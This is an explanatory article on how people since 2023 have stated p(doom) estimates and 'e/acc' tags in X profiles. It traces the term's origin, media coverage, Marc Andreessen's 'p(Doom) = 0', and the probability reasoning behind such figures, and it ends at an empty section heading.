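# Stating p(doom) in X (Twitter) profiles since 2023

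## What is p(doom), and why did opinions about AI appear in X profiles in 2023?

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) means the probability of an event A. People mostly give it as a percentage, so somebody who sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe "has a p(doom) of 10%". From 2023, some users of X, the social network called Twitter until July of that year, wrote such a figure into their profiles. Others added a tag for their side of the argument over AI, above all "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. The earliest known uses of "p(doom)" and "e/acc" are thirteen years apart and came from people with quite different purposes.

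### What the number means

A p(doom) expresses a degree of belief. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that a p(doom) of 20% does not mean doom has happened in 20% of some set of comparable cases. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of the term, compares it with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to find that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but nobody has records of civilisations that built advanced AI, so a p(doom) rests on the judgement of the person giving it.

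People also mean different things by "doom". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes it as a catch-all for several catastrophes, from people using AI to make biological weapons to AI systems escaping human control. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean something well short of extinction. Some people also assume that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) gets built, while others do not. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues for dropping the term because of this ambiguity.

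### From a forum comment to the newspapers

The earliest known use of p(doom) is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for rationalists, an internet community devoted to clear reasoning and removing cognitive bias. Tyler was disagreeing with a gloomy essay on whether humanity's Earth was a failing one. Tyler wrote that people had wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and asked why they had "so consistently overestimated" p(doom). Tyler suspected that people who want to save the world have a motive to announce its end, and that doom attracts attention. One example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had given a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*.

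This comment differs from later uses of the term in two ways. Tyler used the term to mock high estimates, and doom meant the end of the world from any cause, with no mention of AI. The examples were Rees, Al Gore and the Doomsday Clock, the symbolic clock on which atomic scientists show how near they think catastrophe is.

In a rival account, the term began as a joke. Cosmos Institute places the joke in rationalist circles in the late 2000s, while PrivacyTools' wiki entry *P(doom)* attributes it to AI researchers. The rationalist version fits the date and place of Tyler's comment and may be a vague memory of the same community. The researcher version fits less well, since Tyler was writing as a forum regular and the comment, though sarcastic in places, makes a serious complaint. Tyler's comment is better evidence than the joke because it is dated, but it does not rule out earlier use in conversation.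 Tyler did not define the expression, which suggests that readers could understand it without explanation. LessWrong users habitually wrote probabilities in this notation. In another early exchange there about organisations that warn of doom, participants also used "P(risk)" and "p(success)", and one remarked that comparing values of p(success) was rather pointless until everyone meant the same thing by "success".

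Many people later assumed that the term was coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and for two decades the best-known person warning about AI. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* records its author's surprise at learning that Yudkowsky disliked the term. Yudkowsky had long tried to stop acquaintances at parties from swapping made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, and complained that people then "invented 'p(doom)' to trade around instead". His account is hostile, but it gives a fair idea of how the term was used between 2009 and 2023, as shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers who already knew the argument and wanted to find out quickly where the other person stood.

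In 2023 more people began to discuss the risks of AI publicly. In March OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the development of more powerful systems. More than a thousand people signed it at first, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In May Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, left Google and began to warn of the dangers in public. Later that month the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI". Reporters began asking such people for their p(doom), and in July Bengio put his at around 20%. A survey that year asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control within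 a hundred years. The median answer was 5%, but a minority with very high estimates raised the mean to 14.4%.

By December the term had reached the general press. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) introduced it as slang that was "apparently sweeping the tech world", explained it as a score out of 100, and called it a way to "signal your opinion". The writer's own score was 0.05. Still, someone who saw the term in a stranger's profile in 2023 would probably have needed to work in technology, or follow people who did, to understand it. According to Axios, millions of ordinary people discovered p(doom) in September 2026, when a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views on X.

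### Names, handles and bios

An X account has a handle, a display name and a bio. The handle begins with "@", is unique to the account and appears in its web address. It can have up to 15 characters, and X allows only letters, numbers and underscores, which rules out the slash in "e/acc" and the brackets in "p(doom)". The display name can have up to 50 characters. It can be a real name, a business name or something playful, and the owner can change it at any time. The bio is a self-description of up to 160 characters, according to X's *How to customize your profile*.

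X shows the display name beside every post and reply, while the bio appears on the profile page. A p(doom) figure in the display name therefore accompanies everything its owner writes, including posts unrelated to AI, while one in the bio mostly reaches people who visit the profile. "P(doom) = 10%" takes up thirteen characters and fits easily into either of these short fields, but a display name has little room left to say which catastrophe the owner means, by when and on what assumptions.

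The history is also hard to write because names are so easy to change. X shows an account's current name beside all its posts, so a post from 2023 may not show the name its author used then. The remaining evidence consists of screenshots, archived copies and reports by journalists who noticed the names at the time.

People used these fields to declare allegiances long before AI came up. *A Method to Analyze Multiple Social Identities in Twitter Bios* (Pathak, Madani and Joseph, 2021) uses the term "personal identifier" for the varied ways people signal social identity in bios, and presents a method for extracting every such identifier from a given bio. *Measuring Dimensions of Self-Presentation in Twitter Bios* (2023) also treats bios as a source on shared identity, and cites earlier work in which they reflected current social movements. People used display names more playfully. McMaster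 University's *Impersonation and parody* describes users taking spooky names for Halloween and, after Musk bought Twitter and changed its verification system, the comedian Kathy Griffin and others renaming themselves "Elon Musk" in protest, for which Griffin was suspended. So a user who added a few characters about AI in 2023 was following an established custom, and other users could read the addition as a statement of belief or as a joke.

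### Where "e/acc" came from

The e/acc tag began on Twitter, more or less as a joke among friends. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces the exchange. On 31 May 2022 one user announced having "just invented a new philosophy with the boys", and another replied with the name. A newsletter published the same day defined the idea at length. The movement's most visible founder posted as "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes identified in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google who had started an AI hardware company. Verdon later admitted to The New Atlantis that the first announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", internet slang for a deliberately unserious post.

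*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022 by the pseudonymous e/acc founders Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, starts from the physical claim that life arose because matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. The founders see technology and markets as the same kind of force. They think nobody can stop it and people should help it along until it brings about a "technocapital singularity", roughly a runaway growth of machine intelligence. They have said that they support work on making AI reliable and beneficial, but they reject fear as the main guide to policy.

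The name "e/acc", short for "effective accelerationism", borrows from two movements. Accelerationism, the idea that capitalism and technology should run faster, goes back to the British philosopher Nick Land, and its followers on Twitter already labelled their camps with tags such as "left/acc", "right/acc" and "u/acc" (for "unconditional"). "Effective" is a dig at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Along with the rationalists, it had championed research on the dangers of AI for years. The New Atlantis calls the name a "jab", and Language Log's *Effective X* quotes a report that calls it a "riff". Readers who knew the reference could tell from the five-character tag both what a user believed and whom they opposed. Early posts reproduced by Know Your Meme already show the tag in account names: "Beff Jezos - e/acc" and "bayeslord (e/acc)".

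### The tag spreads

Few people noticed e/acc in 2022. The posts about it that Know Your Meme selected from June and October of that year got around 200 likes each. In March 2023, an e/acc meme by the musician Grimes got more than 4,200 likes and 760,000 views. These examples are hand-picked and Grimes already had a large audience, so the figures don't measure growth. But other sources give the same timing, including a report quoted by Language Log that says e/acc "took off in 2023".

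The New Atlantis explains the tag's popularity as a reaction to warnings about AI from the people who built it, which followed the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 and increased after the open letter and the extinction statement. Technologists who found these warnings timid, or who were tired of a decade of public criticism of their industry, wanted a way to object. Many of them did not work on AI. A tag suited them because they could add it in a few seconds without having to argue about thermodynamics or probability. This is one magazine's interpretation, but it does account for why the tag caught on a year after its invention, and why it did so among investors and founders.

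In September 2023 The Irish Times reported that effective accelerationism (e/acc) had "begun popping up in user profiles" on X. It said that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, had added the tag to their profiles. The New Atlantis lists both men as e/acc sympathisers, along with the technology founders Chris Prucha and Ciaran Lee and the science investor Jim O'Neill, but says only that "some" of the five used the tag, as a sign of solidarity.

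Ordinary users copied them. In *E/acc rising*, written just after Forbes named Verdon, Santiago Cortés found that some of the tagged profiles belonged to well-connected Silicon Valley figures and many more to regular users, who perhaps hoped to be grouped with Andreessen and Tan. Daniel Bashir, a machine learning engineer whom Santiago Cortés interviewed, had noticed the label on more and more profiles a few months earlier, which matches the date of the Irish Times report. By then the tag had at least seven variants, and one Twitter user was mocking the practice as "pronouns for tech people". These observations come from people who spent time on the site but did not count profiles, so it is unknown how common the tag became.

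In November 2023, a slogan in an X display name reached Fortune magazine. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and much of Silicon Valley blamed the "doomers", a mostly derogatory name for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" that weekend. Fortune's *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) quoted one of the angrier replies and attributed it to the account "Beff Jezos — e/acc".

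None of these reports on the tag mentions a p(doom) figure in anyone's profile. Andreessen's "p(Doom) = 0", the best-documented profile figure, comes from other coverage. The dates so far run on two tracks:

| Date | The "e/acc" tag | The term p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | | Tyler uses it in a LessWrong comment |
| May–June 2022 | Twitter users coin the tag and its founders put it in their display names | |
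| March–July 2023 | Grimes's meme brings it a large audience | GPT-4 appears; Hinton and Bengio warn of the dangers; Bengio gives a figure of around 20% |
| September 2023 | The Irish Times reports it in the profiles of Andreessen and Tan | |
| November 2023 | Lichtenberg quotes an account with the tag in its name | |
| December 2023 | Santiago Cortés describes ordinary users copying it | Business Insider explains it to readers as new slang |

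## Who put a figure or a symbol in their profile, and how was it reported?

Marc Andreessen is the only well-documented case of a named person with a p(doom) figure in an X profile. In *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, a March 2024 New Yorker article about people who fear AI and the technologists who oppose them, Andrew Marantz reported that Andreessen had added "E/acc" and "p(Doom) = 0" to his bio. Marantz also reported that people on both sides put the symbols of media player buttons in their display names. Other reporters who looked at profiles wrote about the e/acc tag, and those who wrote about p(doom) in 2023 mostly described people asking each other for a figure in conversation.

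### Andreessen's zero

Andreessen had been arguing against the idea that AI will cause human extinction since at least 6 June 2023, when he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay against the warnings that had followed the release of GPT-4. He called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argued that living things compete to survive because they evolved to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people write, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals of its own and will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

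Andreessen then compared the people giving the warnings to two groups from Prohibition in the United States. The "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, and the "bootleggers" made money once it was illegal. In the AI debate, he said, the Baptists were the true believers and the bootleggers were executives who would profit from rules that kept out competitors. He called the believers a cult and complained that they could not name a test that would prove them wrong. Gordon (2023) covered the essay for Fortune the next day and ended with Andreessen's message to readers who wanted strict limits on what AI may say: most people "neither agree with your ideology nor want to see you win".

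The tag in Andreessen's bio is easier to date than the number. On 28 July 2023, Hasan Chowdhury wrote in Business Insider about technology leaders with e/acc in their Twitter profiles. The headline named Andreessen, so he had probably added the tag within eight weeks of the essay. The Irish Times reported the tag on 7 September. Neither that report nor the one by Lichtenberg on Andreessen's posts in November mentions the number. Marantz's article is the earliest known report of the number, so Andreessen had added it by March 2024. He may have added it with the tag in the summer of 2023 or some months later, and only a dated copy of the profile page could settle this.

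On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which goes further than the June essay. In it he lists "existential risk" as one of the names for a long campaign against technology. He also argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls such deaths a form of murder. The headline of Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) highlighted its vision of 50 billion people settling other planets. The manifesto ends with a list of people to read, and the first two names are the X handles of the e/acc founders, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. Max Olson, who recommended the manifesto to his readers, wrote that it was very close to his own beliefs. He also wondered whether this ideology, "along with e/acc and others", was slowly becoming a religion, four months after Andreessen had called the other side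 a cult.

Andreessen's "p(Doom) = 0" seems to be a joke at the expense of people who estimate p(doom), since it uses the notation of the people he had attacked with a value that none of them would give. Isaac King, who had argued about the subject at length on Twitter, wrote in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that "the e/acc crowd" commonly dismissed p(doom) as a made-up, meaningless number. Andreessen's complaint that nobody could test the danger is close to this view, and anyone who holds it has little reason to work out an estimate.

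But zero agrees with what Andreessen had argued at length, that it is a category error to think AI could want to kill people. If that is right, the danger doesn't exist. Other prominent sceptics allowed a tiny chance. Sean Thomas wrote in The Spectator in March 2024 that Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, thought an AI apocalypse less likely than an asteroid strike. The software engineer Grady Booch compared the probability to that of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him. Both men were joking, and both meant that the risk was negligible. Andreessen was probably doing the same, though zero is an odd probability to give.

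In his June essay, Andreessen went through five fears about AI and rejected four, but he accepted the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. Some people count a catastrophe of that kind as doom, so his zero makes most sense as an answer to a narrower question, whether AI will turn on humanity by itself. His firm invests in AI companies, which strict regulation could hurt, so critics could call him a bootlegger too. That interest gives him a motive to advertise his zero, but it does not show that he was insincere.

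### Player buttons in display names

The symbols Marantz described come from the controls of a tape or video player. Accelerationists used the fast-forward emoji and their opponents used stop or pause, so other users could see which side someone was on without opening the profile.

Each button matches a demand that people were making in 2023. The fast-forward button represents acceleration. The pause button matches the open letter of March 2023, and the stop button matches the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in TIME that same month that a pause was not enough and that governments should shut the work down. His display name was followed by a stop button in many of the posts that newsletters and forums reproduced in the following years. Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, put a pause button between her first name and surname.

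These buttons show what a person wants done, not how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone with a p(doom) of 5% may want a pause because they think a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction is far too high, while someone at 20% may oppose one, perhaps because a less careful country would carry on. Yudkowsky's stop button is therefore a documented profile symbol but not a profile figure, even though his estimate was well known from elsewhere.

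### The missing figures

There is no reliable report of a named safety advocate putting a p(doom) figure in an X bio or display name, though several have made their estimates public. Thomas's published list gives Yudkowsky's as above 99%, that of Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as above 80%, and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, as 70%. Thomas called nearly all the numbers on the list "deeply scary".

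Where the origin of a p(doom) figure is known, it is usually an interview, a talk or an essay. Business Insider took an estimate by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano from a podcast. Christiano had also given separate probabilities in an April 2023 blog post for human extinction, for AI taking control, and for people irreversibly ruining their future in some way. Geoffrey Hinton gave his figure in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. People could also give a number in a post on X. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did so in October 2026, and said his 50% applied only if somebody builds superintelligence.

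King comes closest to describing high figures as badges. He wrote in January 2024 that many people had "started using a high p(doom) as an ingroup signal" or to start a conversation, but he named nobody and did not mention profiles. He labelled the essay "complete speculation", somewhat informed by his arguments on Twitter. His one specific example of group pressure was a joke that effective altruists now turned away people whose p(doom) was too low. He remembered it from a Twitter post that he could not find again. The essay is decent evidence that some people showed off high numbers, but not that they did so in their bios.

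Andreessen's is the only named accelerationist account known so far to have put "p(doom)=0" in its profile. Lichtenberg recorded Beff Jezos's display name with the tag but no number. Ordinary users may well have copied Andreessen's zero, as they had copied the tag, but no reporter is known to have recorded this.

This imbalance between the two sides could have several causes, all of them conjecture. Reporters look at the profiles of famous people, and Andreessen is one of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley. People who think AI could kill everyone may also want to explain their number, which a bio has little room for, while a zero needs less explanation. People with high estimates also seldom called themselves doomers; others gave them that name, and a large percentage in a bio would have encouraged its use. With a sample of one, there may have been no imbalance at all, and safety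 advocates with a number in their bios may have had fewer journalists among their readers.

There is no known count of profiles with p(doom) figures or the emojis. Estimates of how common the e/acc tag was, such as Santiago Cortés's for Studio Dirt, are also impressions rather than counts. Smith (2023), in *Can Marc Andreessen’s e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, called the tag a "new profile badge of honour" for the kind of founder who had once displayed pictures of bored apes, a series of digital collectibles fashionable a few years earlier. Smith was writing for readers who spend a lot of time online and expected them to have noticed the tag.

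Counting these profiles would have been difficult. Researchers used to collect Twitter bios in bulk through the company's free data service, but Twitter announced in early 2023, just before the practice appeared, that it would end free access. A search for "p(doom)" could also turn up fans of the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard, which named its record label p(doom) Records in 2024. The fast-forward emoji also has many uses unrelated to AI.

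### What reporters described in 2023 and 2024

The press used the term p(doom) some months before it became fashionable. In *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) wrote on 7 July that executives and safety researchers had been offering p(doom) predictions "for the past few months".

The best-known article on the subject, Kevin Roose's *Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric* (New York Times, 6 December 2023), is about people asking each other for their p(doom) in person. Roose described p(doom) as a common icebreaker among technology workers in San Francisco. Strangers had asked him for his number at two events that year, and Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, said the subject came up at almost every dinner. Roose also collected figures from well-known people, including 15% from Lina Khan, then chair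 of the Federal Trade Commission, who told him directly.

Within a day of Roose's article, Business Insider quoted it and joked that the strangers might really have been asking for the "pee room". It also tied the number to a camp more firmly than Roose had, saying a high p(doom) "means you're a doomer". Fast Company published an explainer the same day. According to Best of AI's summary of the explainer, *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric* (2023), p(doom) had become a common conversation topic that people used to gauge each other's opinions. Neither Business Insider's article nor the summary of Fast Company's piece mentions profiles.

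Four days after the p(doom) article, which described the term as a topic for dinner, Roose published another in the New York Times about the accelerationists. He noted that Andreessen and Garry Tan had added the e/acc tag to their social media profiles. TechCrunch had covered the rival camps in November, under a title that ended "how to flaunt your AI priors". A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before seeing new evidence. The title doesn't show that anyone put a number in their profile, since people can also flaunt an opinion in a post or at a party.

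The main reports fall into two groups, with Marantz's article as the link between them:

| Date | Writer or outlet | Subject | Where people stated their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2023 | Eisikovits | p(doom) | Predictions by executives and researchers |
| 28 July 2023 | Chowdhury | e/acc | Profiles |
| 7 September 2023 | The Irish Times | e/acc | Profiles |
| 6 December 2023 | Roose | p(doom) | Dinners and technology events |
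| 7 December 2023 | Business Insider | p(doom) | Conversation |
| 7 December 2023 | Fast Company, as summarised by Best of AI | p(doom) | Conversation |
| 10 December 2023 | Roose | e/acc | Profiles |
| 14 December 2023 | Smith | e/acc | Profiles |
| March 2024 | Marantz | Both | Andreessen's bio; emojis in display names |

The only p(doom) figure that any of these writers is known to have found in a profile belonged to one man, who was making fun of the idea. But a reader who put several of these articles together could easily have concluded that people all over Silicon Valley were writing their p(doom) in their profiles.

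## What does a bare figure in a profile tell a reader?

A reader who sees "p(doom) = 20%" in a stranger's bio learns roughly how worried that person is. To compare the figure with anyone else's, the reader would also need to know which catastrophe the person means, by what date, on what conditions, and how firmly they believe the number. Andreessen's "p(Doom) = 0" leaves all of this out. Lack of space is only part of the reason people omit these details, since "P(human extinction from AI by 2100) = 20%" takes up 41 characters, about a quarter of a bio. Another reason is that the short form is the one people recognise.

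### Two people at 20%

Suppose that Ana and Ben both write "p(doom) = 20%" in their bios. Ana means that there is a 20% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. Ben means that there is a 20% chance of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence, which he thinks 30% likely by 2100. His figure is a conditional probability: the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. To compare it with Ana's, a reader has to multiply it by the probability of the assumption:

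P(extinction by 2100) = P(extinction if superintelligence is built) × P(superintelligence by 2100) = 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

So Ben's comparable figure is 6%, less than a third of Ana's. The calculation assumes that AI poses no risk without superintelligence, and that any extinction would happen before 2100. If Ben put the risk without superintelligence at 1%, his total would rise to 6.7%. If he thought extinction might come many decades after superintelligence, his total would fall below 6%.

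Ana and Ben both list 20% in their bios, but they could disagree sharply about whether people could control a superintelligence. Suppose Ana shares Ben's view that superintelligence is 30% likely and that nothing weaker is dangerous. For her overall probability of doom to be 20%, she must think that superintelligence, once built, would have a 67% chance of killing everyone. Ben puts that chance at 20%.

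People do use Ben's form: Geoffrey Irving's 50% had the same condition.

Another condition is what people do about the danger. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes one of Yudkowsky's objections to the term, that a useful estimate would be "action-conditional", meaning that it would give the probability of doom under a particular course of action. The post suggests at least separating the risk if people build superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. *In partial defence of p(doom)* shows how much the two can differ. It puts p(doom) at around 80%, and most of the other 20% comes from the hope that the US government will stop everyone from building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely. Without that hope, the figure would be close to 100%. Somebody who thought the technology just as deadly but had more faith in governments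 could write 10% in a bio.

Writers can lose track of an estimate's deadline even when they have plenty of room to state it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction "within the next decade", and a few sentences later gives the deadline as 2030. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) sets the same estimate beside an earlier one in which Hubinger put "existential risk from AI" at around 80%. Hubinger could hold both views, because the earlier estimate had no ten-year limit and probably covered more than extinction.

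### One person with several figures

Ana and Ben at least mean the same thing by "doom", but the word can cover several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over the future but might still be alive and prosperous. Some definitions add a vaguer category of "similarly bad outcomes". Benthall (2026) took the title phrase of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from an AI researcher and asked what could be similarly bad to extinction.

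People often asked Paul Christiano for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI. In an April 2023 blog post, he answered several versions of that question, using "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but they build smarter AI and a takeover follows later | 7% |
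| **Any AI takeover** | **22%** |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
| **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |

The 46% chance of a ruined future is the sum of 22% for a takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other outcomes, such as a permanent dystopia. The 22% for a takeover and the 20% for mass death overlap, because both include the 11% chance of a takeover with mass death.

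Christiano could therefore have put 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% in a bio without changing his views. None of these is strictly a probability of extinction, since by "most humans" he meant more than half. They also take into account the efforts he expected people to make. When a reader asked about a world in which nobody tried to prevent a takeover, he gave about 50% instead of 15%.

He wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that readers should treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he advised people not to defer even to that.

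Two people can also give the same figure for different reasons, so a reader who sees it in both their bios cannot tell whether they fear the same thing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits p(doom) into four component probabilities and points out that scenarios with the same total can have quite different effects on economic growth and human welfare.

### What a zero means

Taken literally, a p(doom) of 0 is a much stronger claim than a p(doom) of 0.1%. The difference appears when new evidence comes in. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds:

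new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real

Somebody who starts at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. Suppose they then see evidence that is 100 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Their odds become 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 91%. Somebody who starts at 0% stays there however much evidence arrives, because multiplying zero by 100 still gives zero.

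Yudkowsky's essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* uses a logarithmic scale on which a tenfold increase in the odds adds 10 decibels. Even odds are 0 decibels, a probability of 0.1% is about −30, and a probability of zero is minus infinity. On this scale, 0.1% is therefore closer to even odds than to zero.

The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended keeping probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The exception for logic could cover Andreessen's category-error argument, but the argument itself might be wrong. Somebody who was 99% sure of the argument, and who would put the danger at 5% if it failed, should put the overall probability at 0.05%.

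Probability theory permits a p(doom) of zero, so Cosmos Institute goes too far when it calls Andreessen's zero "a logical impossibility" on the grounds that nobody can rule out an event whose conditions nobody has tested. The trouble with a zero is that a person who really holds one can never learn that it was a mistake.

Small probabilities can also matter in practice. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. Someone who puts the probability at exactly zero sees no risk to reduce. Cosmos Institute warns that because the stakes are so large, calculations of this kind let almost any tiny probability dominate a decision. That is a good reason to be cautious about the multiplication,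 but not to treat 0.1% as zero.

A zero in a bio should probably be read more charitably, as "negligible". When people say there is "zero chance" of their being ready by six, nobody takes them to mean that no evidence could change their minds. Anyone who rounds to whole percentages will also write 0.4% as 0. This reading makes the objection from Bayes' rule mostly irrelevant, but it also makes the figure vaguer, because "negligible" could mean one in three hundred or one in a billion.

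### The charge of false precision

In September and October 2026, after Hubinger's estimate spread well beyond the AI industry, several writers criticized the habit of giving such numbers. Wright, writing for Gizmodo, objected to "cloaking ultimately subjective hunches in seemingly objective statistics" when nobody has a formula for the odds. Shendruk, in the newsletter Not-Ship, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, added that the public takes a senior researcher's percentage as an expert finding, though nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Even *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that treats p(doom) as a serious metric, says there is no standard method for calculating it.

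In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) applies the approach of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tests forecasters by tying predictions to something measurable, setting a deadline, and waiting. This is of little use for a prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it. Harford prefers a project of Tetlock's in which AI forecasters also estimate the chances of smaller disasters, down to a thousand deaths, because people can check those estimates and may learn something about the larger ones. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These estimates include an event and a date, which a bio usually leaves out.

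Surveys give the critics some support. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5%. Another group, asked about the same outcome arising because humans could not control AI, gave a median of 10%. That is only one way the outcome could happen, so its probability should be no higher. The paper also cites a study in which college graduates' answers differed nearly a millionfold depending on how researchers asked the question. The graduates gave far lower estimates when they first saw examples of very unlikely events.

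An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that study, commented under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that experts were probably less susceptible, because most had already thought about the subject. That seems reasonable, and people who put a p(doom) in their bio have presumably thought about it too. But the doubling among AI researchers suggests that experts are still susceptible.

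A self-selected audience can shift the numbers even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard that added the condition "unimpeded" to the researchers' question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The extra word may have raised it, but people who attend a talk on AI risk are likely to be worried already. People who advertise a p(doom) are likely to be worried too, so an average of profile figures would be a poor guide to what anyone else thinks.

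### What a rough number can still do

Defenders of p(doom) mostly accept that it is a hunch. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* compares a fair coin, a coin biased towards an unknown side, and an unknown process with two possible results. A person with no further information should say 50% in all three cases, and the number is a legitimate summary of what that person believes. But it leaves out how much new evidence should change the belief. Ten heads in a row should barely change the estimate for a coin known to be fair, but should change it a good deal for the biased one. A bare 50% in a bio could come from years of work or a casual guess. A range helps a little. Emmett Shear, briefly the head of OpenAI in 2023, gave his as 5% to 50%, and "p(doom) = 5–50%" would take only fifteen characters in a bio.

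Liron Shapira, host of the interview show Doom Debates, makes the best practical case for asking people their p(doom). His own figure is 50%, which appears in the title of a podcast episode, *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. Replying to a critic on LessWrong, he agreed that if everyone's estimate lay between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests did not accept that range, and some gave figures such as 0.1%. He thinks the answer gives about one bit of information, as much as a yes or no, but an important one. His example was a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, at over 90%, and the policy writer Dean Ball, at under 0.1%. He found that their disagreement about policy made much more sense once they had given their numbers.

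The critics are right that the exact figure means little. A reader can't infer anything from the difference between 20% and 25% in a bio, and neither figure measures the danger. Shapira is also right that 0.1% and 50% reflect different beliefs. The critics' arguments don't refute this, because they are about whether the figure describes the world, and he uses it as evidence of what the person believes.

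His sorting works less well in a bio than on his show, where he can ask guests what they mean. Christiano's four figures all fall between 10% and 90%, so a reader would have put him in the right group whichever he chose. Ben's 20% would put him there too, but his comparable figure of 6% would not. Readers are less likely to misread figures near the ends of the scale, but they still can. Someone who expects AI to kill nearly everyone but keep a few thousand people alive could honestly put the probability of extinction near zero.

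## Did the figures become signs of which side a person was on?

A p(doom) figure in a profile is a sign of allegiance if readers learn more from it about which side its owner is on than about what its owner expects to happen. A sincere forecast can also show allegiance, since someone who expects a catastrophe may want to be seen among people who agree. The difference shows in how the owner treats the number. A forecaster changes the estimate when new evidence arrives, and says which event it refers to and by when. Someone showing allegiance can leave the number unchanged and undefined for years, and will probably put it next to other labels of the same camp.

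Andreessen's p(doom) of zero looks more like a sign of allegiance than a prediction. He didn't define "doom" in his bio, and he put the e/acc tag next to the number. Nobody knows whether he revised the figure. The player-button emoji in display names are a simpler case because they aren't predictions.

### King's case against the term

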